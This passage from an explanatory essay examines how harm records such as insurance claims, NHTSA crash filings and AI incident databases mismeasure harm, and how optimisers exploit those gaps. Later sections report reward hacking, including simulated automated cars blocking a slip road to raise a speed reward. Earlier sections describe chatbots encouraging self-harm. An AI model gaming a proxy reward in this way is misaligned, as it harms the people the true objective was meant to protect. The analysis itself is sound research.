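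Compensation for lost wages makes the claim for the same injury larger when the injured person earns more. Six weeks off work with a broken wrist adds $12,000 to the claim of a person who earns $2,000 a week and $3,000 to the claim of one who earns $500. A retired person loses no wages. A planner that minimised expected payments could therefore lower them by shifting risk onto poorer or older people, if it could predict who they were. Removing income from the model's inputs would not fully solve this, because location can be used to estimate income.

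Lawyers can raise the payment for a given injury by documenting it thoroughly and threatening to sue. People with severe injuries also have more reason to hire a lawyer, so a simple comparison of claims with and without one cannot isolate the lawyer's effect. Medical bills also make up a large part of many payments, and they measure the treatment a person received. Someone who cannot afford a specialist may have a smaller bill and a worse recovery.

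### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers have used algorithms that treat medical cost as a measure of medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The algorithm learned to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims data, without using race. A large teaching hospital used its risk scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care.

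Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and diabetes control.

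The difference arose because the algorithm predicted costs, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to Black patients' poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treat them and how much they trust doctors. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs, its proxy label, would not have revealed the problem. In a simulation that gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

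Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

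Counts of chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but they still come from administrative records. A condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people with poor access to care may have more conditions than their records show. Changing the label could therefore leave some of the original bias in place, and the 84 per cent reduction would not reveal it because it was measured using the same diagnoses.

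In October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm, and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Optum replied that the model predicted cost accurately, as intended. In 2021 Obermeyer and other researchers published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict, compare that with what it actually predicts, and measure the gap for each group.

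### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The driverless taxi company Waymo has used liability claims to compare its cars with human drivers. A liability claim is a request for one party's insurer to pay for harm to somebody else. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline comes from the reinsurer Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

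| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Compared only with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 that had modern safety technology, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The injury result is based on only two claims, both still open when Waymo announced it. If the human baseline is exactly right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 72 to 99 per cent for injury claims and 78 to 95 per cent for property damage claims. Even the lower ends are large improvements, so chance cannot plausibly explain the whole difference.

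Claims have advantages over police reports for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. They include crashes that nobody reported to the police, and insurers have a financial reason to check the damage and who was at fault. Claims also count the same kind of event for both groups. A raw count of crash reports would be unfair to driverless car companies, because they must report many minor crashes that a human driver would not.

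Claims also partly avoid a problem with comparing injuries, which is that an empty driverless car has no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that about half of driverless crashes happened with nobody aboard, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Human drivers who cause a crash cannot claim for their own injuries under their own liability cover, so the human baseline in the claims study excludes those injuries. Passengers can still claim, so differences in how many passengers the cars carry would still affect the comparison.

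Counts of liability claims measure only part of safety. Waymo describes them as a proxy for collisions in which the driver was at fault. If a driverless car brakes sharply and unnecessarily and the car behind hits it, the insurer may hold the following driver responsible. A planner trained to minimise liability claims would learn that such collisions carry almost no penalty. The counts also give a claim for a bruise the same weight as a claim for a permanent disability.

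People may also be more or less likely to file a claim when the other party is Waymo. Human drivers sometimes settle minor damage privately, which keeps it out of the human baseline and makes Waymo's advantage look too small. Footage from the cameras on Waymo's cars could help the company defeat claims that a human driver would have lost, which would make its advantage look too large.

In an earlier version of the study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected to the human baseline because Swiss Re had estimated how far its insured drivers travelled, which could make their claim rate inaccurate. They also criticised the study for merging results from San Francisco and Phoenix,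 which are very different places to drive. The larger study's headline results merge four cities, which could hide important differences, since IIHS found 68 per cent fewer crashes overall in its comparison of crash reports but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco.

Waymo conducted the claims research with Swiss Re, so it helped design and report its own evaluation. Swiss Re had insurance data that independent researchers rarely see, but this also makes the baseline harder for them to check. The IIHS comparison provides some independent support for the direction of the result.

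### Pricing liability for automated vehicles and AI agents

Insurers need to predict future claims, and automated systems give them little history to work from. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a way to estimate the risk in a city by borrowing evidence from others. The basic calculation is a weighted average:

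estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of driving in the city. Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, where the average rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles. Phoenix had a rate of 2.9 and a Z of 0.46, so its estimate is 4.4. Austin had a rate of 10.2, but Waymo had driven far less there, so its Z was only 0.12. Its estimate is 6.1.

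These are crashes reported to NHTSA, and Jang warns that insurers cannot treat them as liability claims. The crash rate is roughly ten times the claim rate in the Swiss Re study, which was about 0.43 per million miles. Crash reports include every qualifying collision regardless of fault, while claims require somebody to seek payment from Waymo. Using a single factor to convert crashes to claims would also be unreliable, because the share of crashes that lead to claims probably varies by crash type and city.

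For cities with no Waymo crashes in the data, a more elaborate model gives more weight to existing cities with similar roads, population and crash history. Jang says the similarity measure was trained on human drivers' claim frequency, but its crash data come from NHTSA's file of fatal crashes. Deaths are a small and unusual part of what liability insurers pay for, so cities with similar fatal crash records could still have very different claims.

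The model's forecasts for new cities also look too low. It predicts 1.2 reported crashes per million miles in Boston, although it treats Boston as very similar to San Francisco, where the rate was 7.0. The likely reason is that these forecasts appear to leave out the effect of the software version. The version in about 99 per cent of the crash records multiplies the model's baseline rate by about six. The 95 per cent interval for Boston, from 0.14 to 8.3, includes San Francisco's rate, but an insurer that set its price from the central estimate could charge far too little.

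AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight, are harder to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the risk now falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer could pay for an agent's mistake under one of these policies without recording that AI was involved. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI risks from their policies, which could keep the loss out of claims records altogether, even though somebody still suffers it.

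Past claims also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a two-year-old claim comes from an agent that could handle tasks only about one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can. Small past losses may therefore be little guide to what current agents can do. Trout and colleagues also point out that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for many policyholders at once. An insurer cannot estimate the size of such a loss from the claims of years in which none occurred.

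Trout and colleagues propose substituting performance test results for some of the missing claims history. Insurers can test the current version of an agent before it causes a loss, without waiting for claims. But a test of how often an agent fails does not measure how much each failure will cost or who will bear that cost. Insurers need records of real incidents to learn this, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they build a shared database. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and many of the others work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in what they recommend.

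## Incident databases for automated vehicles and other AI systems

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. In the United States, companies that make or operate automated vehicles must already report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Their content depends on what a company knows about its own vehicles and how it fills in the form. Most other AI systems have no comparable public file, so volunteers and the OECD compile incidents from the news, which makes their databases dependent on what journalists cover.

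### What vehicle companies must report

The current crash-reporting rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply only to companies that NHTSA has named. They differ for automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the crash had one of the outcomes below.

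| Outcome | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the middle of the next month | No report |
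| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company's reporting deadline starts when it hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. Failing to report can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Driverless cars also carry sensors that record most impacts, so the reporting probability r(x) for their crashes should be much higher than in a police file.

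NHTSA left the gap in the last row on purpose. The agency explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one, because reports of minor bumps seldom help its investigations. That makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but a car that brakes for no reason can cause this kind of crash. A harm function fitted to these files would be based on few light knocks from behind, so it would overestimate how severe rear impacts usually are.

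NHTSA also does not collect mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, describes a larger problem with the Level 2 files. Private owners drive most of these cars, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits the data or the owner reports it. If two manufacturers' cars each had 100 reportable crashes, but one manufacturer learned of 90 because its cars had better data connections and the other learned of 30, the first manufacturer's cars would look three times as dangerous.

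### How filings become a list of crashes

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang turned the filings for automated driving systems from 2021 to 2026 into a list of distinct crashes. Many of the 3,773 filings were updates or second reports of the same crash, and others described events in car parks or with the system switched off. Jang kept 2,450 incidents, so a simple count of filings would be 54 per cent too high.

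Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. For 2021 to 2024, a search for "None" finds 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Including remote operators raises the total to 576. A developer who used the narrower search to study driverless cars in general would have data almost entirely from Waymo.

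Tows are a poor measure of severity in these files. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. If tows reflected damage, the imbalance should run the other way, because the automated vehicle is usually stationary when another vehicle hits it. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators collecting any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor.

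The number of crashes that count as serious depends on which vehicles' tows are included. Of the 2,450 crashes, 1,052 involved a tow, airbag deployment or visible injury, but only 384 qualify if a tow counts only when it is of the other party's vehicle. When every tow was included, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but none remained when only the other party's tows were included.

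The form also has space for a written narrative, which the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Jang used a language model to judge from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form in 512 crashes, but the model labelled 46.3 per cent of these not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the police. For the same reason, it missed 17.9 per cent of crashes with an airbag deployment and 7.5 per cent of those with an injury.

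Operators' wording can mislead a model too. In 26 crashes, the contact areas marked on the form showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched the form in only seven. The model tended to follow the framing in the companies' narratives, even though it was instructed to ignore fault. NHTSA has rejected calls for independent verification of the reports, which it says would delay them, but it does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints.

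### Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

An operator must report a scrape that causes $1,100 of damage to a driverless car, but human drivers often don't report similar scrapes to anyone. Suppose driverless cars have 5 reported crashes per million miles, and police files contain 4 per million for human drivers on the same roads. The driverless cars seem to crash 25 per cent more often. But if police files lack 53.2 per cent of crashes, as Blincoe and colleagues estimate, the human rate is about 8.5 per million miles and the driverless rate is 41 per cent lower.

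Researchers can correct for this mismatch by raising the human rate to allow for missing crashes, as in the example, but a national average may not fit a particular city or type of crash. Alternatively, they can remove the operator's crashes that would not have reached the police if a human had been driving, which requires a judgement about each one.

The measured reduction in crashes also depends on which crashes are counted. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 7.1 million driverless miles and found that the crash rate was below the human benchmark by 80 per cent for crashes with a reported injury and by 55 per cent for police-reported crashes. Their later study of 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

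IIHS found a 68 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes for Waymo compared with human drivers in the same areas and years. Jang notes that IIHS rated about 22 per cent of the crashes in its sample as reportable or possibly reportable. Police were involved in 16 per cent of the rest. Because the rest made up 78 per cent of the sample, they included about as many police-involved crashes as the group that IIHS rated reportable. If the 68 per cent result counts both "reportable" and "possibly reportable" crashes, adding the other police-involved crashes would lower the reduction to about 50 per cent. Counting human drivers' crashes that should have been reported to the police but weren't would raise it again. The reporting threshold therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to account for all of it.

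Comparisons of severity also need an adjustment for empty cars. The table covers crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 that caused a visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow.

| Type of crash | Share with any injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, nobody aboard | 13.8% |
| Driverless, somebody aboard | 43.8% |
| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Human driver | 65.6% |

Leaving out empty cars narrows the gap between driverless and human crashes by 42 per cent, from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points. This estimate is rough because only 80 of the driverless crashes involved an occupied car, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time of day and speed. But a harm function fitted to the unadjusted reports would clearly underestimate the danger to people in an occupied car.

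Some differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was only 23 to 46 per cent as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 per cent as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. A harm function fitted to police files, such as the Munich one, therefore reflects a different mix of collisions from the one a driverless car will face.

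### Six filters before an incident reaches a news-based database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass before a public database lists it. One incident they consider unlikely to pass involves a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The last column of the table suggests how each filter could stop it.

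| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | Applicants cannot see that their neighbours were also refused |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The lender replaces the model and deletes its scores |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | An internal audit stays confidential |
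| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors find a general pattern but no specific event |

The reporting probability r(x) is the product of the chances of passing each filter, given that the incident passed the earlier ones. If a fatal driverless car crash has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters, it has a 74 per cent chance of being listed. If the credit-scoring case has a 50 per cent chance at each, its chance of being listed is 1.6 per cent, about one forty-seventh as high.

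The final two filters depend on how a database works. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Contributors mostly submit articles they happen to read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents, and the most common source was *The Guardian*. Companies seldom add their own account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 per cent of incidents added since 2023, when editors began recording official responses, had received one.

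The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles as incidents, hazards that could plausibly have caused harm, or neither. The monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so a lawsuit filed a month after an event can appear as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 1,460. Part of that difference comes from duplicates and from articles about general trends, which the AIID's editors try to exclude.

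### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases by trying to count the conversations in which an AI chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the databases for matching entries and, for the AIID, to estimate how many harmful events each entry described.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
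| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful events in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual OECD cases, without duplicates and summaries | 1 | 3 |

Both AIID entries for 2024 describe a person's suicide. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual cases, three report safety tests that produced harmful answers, and three summarise a wider problem. Two of the summaries account for almost all of the increase in estimated events. One reports an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. A single article that contains a large number can therefore add more to the estimate than all the individual deaths in the database combined.

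The monitor's entries needed the opposite correction. Removing duplicates and summaries by hand from the 77 matches left three cases involving four harmed people. None of these counts measures how many harmful conversations occurred, since most never become news.

### Separating harm from exposure

A rising count can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that its failures attract more reporting. If E is exposure (the number of opportunities for harm), q is the chance of harm at each opportunity and r is the reporting probability, then the expected number of recorded events is

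N = E × q × r

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure, E, and total harm, E × q, without relying on the incident counts. To estimate exposure, they combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

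To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave undesired responses. They put the rate at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The estimated number of harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59 per cent probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

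The estimated levels are less reliable than the direction of the trend. OpenAI ran its tests on what it called challenging conversations, so applying the results to every conversation about suicide probably exaggerates the harm. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 to 60 per cent over the period. Character-based chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, could have followed a different trend.

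Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is more robust than estimating absolute harm, because a stable reporting bias cancels out. In this case, the bias changed. AIID matches rose sixfold while estimated harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, so entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6-fold. Chance could explain some of that rise, since there were only two entries in 2024, but counting entries alone would have made harm appear to increase much faster.

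Mengesha and colleagues' second example uses the federal vehicle files. Incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. To estimate the 2025 mileage, they assumed that Waymo accounts for about 58 per cent of all automated driving, midway between estimates of 49 and 68 per cent. Using those two estimates instead gives rates of about 4.4 and 7.5, so the rate fell by between 21 and 54 per cent.

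The example does not adjust for NHTSA's new damage threshold, which took effect halfway through 2025. Some types of minor crashes that counted in 2024 no longer had to be reported, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove no better. Incidents are much more likely to be reported in the federal files than in the news databases, but a rule change can still distort a trend in the federal files.

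### What reporting laws leave out

Laws that require companies to report incidents could remove some of the filters, especially disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main ones for AI in general.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
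| California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of frontier models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State government |

The Californian and New York laws would not cover a wrongful arrest caused by police facial recognition, or most biased lending decisions. The EU's reporting duties cover more, but Mengesha and colleagues say that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Nobody has to combine or publish the European reports, and the two American laws don't require public disclosure either. Regulators may learn a good deal from these reports, but outside researchers and developers will have little new data for estimating harm.

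American securities law requires some public disclosure, but the disclosure is meant to inform investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. They grouped the incidents into 24 types of risk and checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type before or after the incident. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed it at either time.

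Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. One of the incidents that harmed society was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the difference arises because a security breach can cost the company money, while harm spread across a society rarely leads to a claim against it. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

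### From incident counts to priorities

Researchers already use incident databases to decide which harms deserve attention. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 86 per cent of them from the OECD's monitor. They found that harm was more often associated with misuse and failures of deployment or governance than with model defects. They therefore recommend measures beyond content filters, such as checking users' ages and verifying consent before a system generates images of a real person.

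That pattern may be accurate, but news reporting could also produce it. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A journalist can easily describe the police response but usually has no way to find out why the detector failed. Richards and colleagues cite several critics who say that media reports lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a failure. The coding may therefore undercount faults inside models that contributed to harm.

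Jiao and colleagues use the incidents to advise people and don't turn the counts into a training penalty or an evaluation weight. Mengesha and colleagues don't either, but their figures show what could happen if a developer did. Their search of the AIID found 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 and six on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors for 2024. Weighting by entries would make self-harm twice as important as wrongful arrest. The wrongful-arrest entries described an estimated 15 to 71 events, so weighting by events would make self-harm at least 141 times as important, and possibly more than 7,000 times. Neither weighting would reflect how much worse it is to be wrongly arrested than to receive one bad answer from a chatbot.

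## What an optimiser does with a biased cost

A researcher can estimate the total harm a road network causes from a record that misses some of it, provided the missing share is roughly known. An optimiser uses the same record to choose between options, so errors that cancel out in the total can determine which option it picks. It tends to pick options whose harm the record understates, because those look best.

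### When the same share is missing everywhere

Suppose that 40 per cent of harm enters the record, whichever option the optimiser picks. An optimiser that only minimises harm then makes the same choice as it would with complete records, because multiplying every option's harm by 0.4 does not change the order of the options. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference, so this objective is not misspecified by that definition.

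The error matters when reducing harm means giving up speed or profit. Suppose a fast delivery schedule saves 600 hours of driving a year compared with a slow one but causes one more injury. If the company values avoiding an injury at 1,000 hours of driving, it should choose the slow schedule. But the record counts the extra injury as only 0.4 of an injury, worth 400 hours, so the optimiser chooses the fast one.

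Limits on harm also become looser. With a limit of 1 unit of recorded harm, the optimiser can cause 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 units of true harm without exceeding it. Constrained reinforcement learning, as in EthicAR, does not correct this, because training raises the penalty on harm only until the estimated harm is within the limit. A developer who knew that only 40 per cent of harm was recorded could set the limit at 0.4 to keep true harm to 1 unit.

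These examples use the total harm recorded for each option. A planner that takes only severity from crash files, like the Munich one, can err in the opposite direction. In the earlier example where police missed mostly minor crashes, estimated severity was 74 per cent too high. A risk limit of 1 would then allow a true risk of only about 0.57, so the planner would drive more slowly than its developer intended.

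### When some options are recorded worse than others

Uneven recording can reverse the order. The table compares two routes that an optimiser could use for the same traffic.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 10 | 14 |
| Share recorded | 70% | 40% |
| Recorded harms | 7 | 5.6 |
| Recorded harms, scaled up to the correct total | 13.3 | 10.7 |

The optimiser chooses B, which causes 40 per cent more harm than A. Anyone who checks the result against the same record will find 20 per cent less recorded harm than A would have produced.

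The record could still be good enough to estimate the total number of harms. The last row shows that it contains 12.6 of the 24 harms, so a statistician who knows that 52.5 per cent are recorded overall can scale it up to the exact total, but the optimiser would still choose B.

The optimiser wrongly prefers B when B is more harmful than A but the ratio of B's true harm to A's is smaller than the ratio of A's recording rate to B's. Here the ratio of recording rates is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, so B could cause almost 17.5 harms and still look safer. Gaps this large occur in practice. In the American telephone survey, crashes that injured drivers were about 1.8 times as likely to reach the police as crashes that injured pedestrians, although the pedestrian figure is imprecise.

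Collecting more of the same data does not remove the bias. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) used simulated incidents to show that counts of observed incidents depend on both how often incidents happen and how often people report them, so the counts alone cannot be used to separate the two.

Giving harm more weight can make the outcome worse when the harm records are biased. Suppose route A is faster than route B, but B has less recorded harm. An optimiser that gives harm little weight will choose A for its speed. Increasing the weight will eventually move the traffic to B, even if B's actual harm is greater.

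If the record contains none of an option's harm, no weight on the cost can deter the optimiser from choosing it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The training data contain no unsafe event, so the learned cost of both is 0. At any finite weight β, the unsafe action scores 1 − β × 0 = 1 and the safe one scores 0, so the agent picks the unsafe one. The algorithm in that example observes the real cost afterwards and keeps raising β, to no effect. EthicAR adjusts its weight in response to the estimated cost, so the weight would not rise.

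### Searching among many options

Errors can mislead an optimiser even when they are random and every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, adapted here to harm. It compares the option with the lowest estimate, which the optimiser chooses, to the one that is truly the least harmful. The chosen option's estimate is no higher than the other's, and its true harm is no lower, so its true harm minus its estimate is at least as large as the other's. Since that difference averages zero for the least harmful option, the chosen option's estimate is too low on average, or at best correct.

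The effect grows with the number of options. If all of them are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the estimate for the chosen option is too favourable by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Suppose ten routes each cause 10 injuries a year, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate will average about 6.9. Choosing that route adds no injuries, because the routes are equally harmful, but at that estimate it would appear to meet a limit of 7 injuries a year.

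A developer may therefore need one correction for choosing an option and another for predicting its harm. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this point about randomised experiments, where the best way to correct for selection depends on the decision-maker's aim.

Uneven recording adds an error that does not average out. Suppose nine in ten options each cause 10 units of harm, and the record contains 80 per cent of that harm. The rest each cause 15 units, and the record contains 40 per cent. The recorded figures are 8 and 6, so an optimiser that minimises recorded harm chooses a poorly recorded option whenever its search includes one.

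| Options searched | Chance that a poorly recorded option wins | Average recorded harm of the winner | Average true harm of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 41% | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 88% | 6.2 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 6.0 | 15.0 |

As the search widens, recorded harm falls by almost a quarter and true harm rises by over 40 per cent. Real options also differ in how safe they are, so a wider search would find some truly safer ones, and true harm might fall at first.

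A cost model can have the same weakness even if it fits the data well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, noise-free data. An outcome rises steadily with a setting, peaks just before the setting reaches its maximum, then drops to zero. If the peak is 100 and comes at 99 per cent of the maximum, a straight line fitted to the data has a typical error of only about 6. An optimiser that relies on the line chooses the maximum setting, where the line predicts 99.5 but the true outcome is 0.

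Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no method could improve employment over random assignment. The usual evaluation with a predictive model still showed gains of about 60 per cent. Real matching programmes may work, and one research group has since produced estimates for them that do not depend on a predictive model. But the flawed evaluation is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 used a model to calculate the gains, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions. The Munich and EthicAR simulations are circular in the same way.

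### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and harm records can produce all four. In the regressional variant, picking the option with the lowest estimated harm favours options whose harm is underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal variant, an optimiser may reach situations that the records barely cover. In the causal variant, somebody may change a quantity that only accompanies harm, for instance by towing fewer cars after crashes. In the adversarial variant, people or systems may deliberately exploit the gap between the record and the harm.

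*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which average speed was a good guide to commuting time as long as the automated cars drove much as people do. Once training rewarded speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which used the same simulator, explains that the automated cars blocked a slip road so that other vehicles could not join the motorway.

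A harm function fitted to human drivers' crashes could fail in the same way for collisions that only a driverless car would risk.

Optimising an imperfect measure does not always lead to bad results. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied how hard simulated agents optimised a flawed reward. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That percentage cannot be applied to driving, because the environments were small and the flawed rewards were random mixtures. Their test for whether two rewards rank every policy identically is more useful here. It uses the angle between the rewards written as vectors. Uniform underreporting leaves this angle at zero if harm is the whole objective, but generally makes it nonzero if speed counts too.

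Theoretical work suggests that a biased cost becomes more dangerous as the optimiser gets stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a simplified reward, while a less capable one can still improve on the status quo. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimisation stops helping. A planner that compares trajectories for the next two seconds is much closer to the less capable agent, but a company that keeps adding candidates and lengthening the horizon is moving it towards the more capable one.

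### When targets change the record

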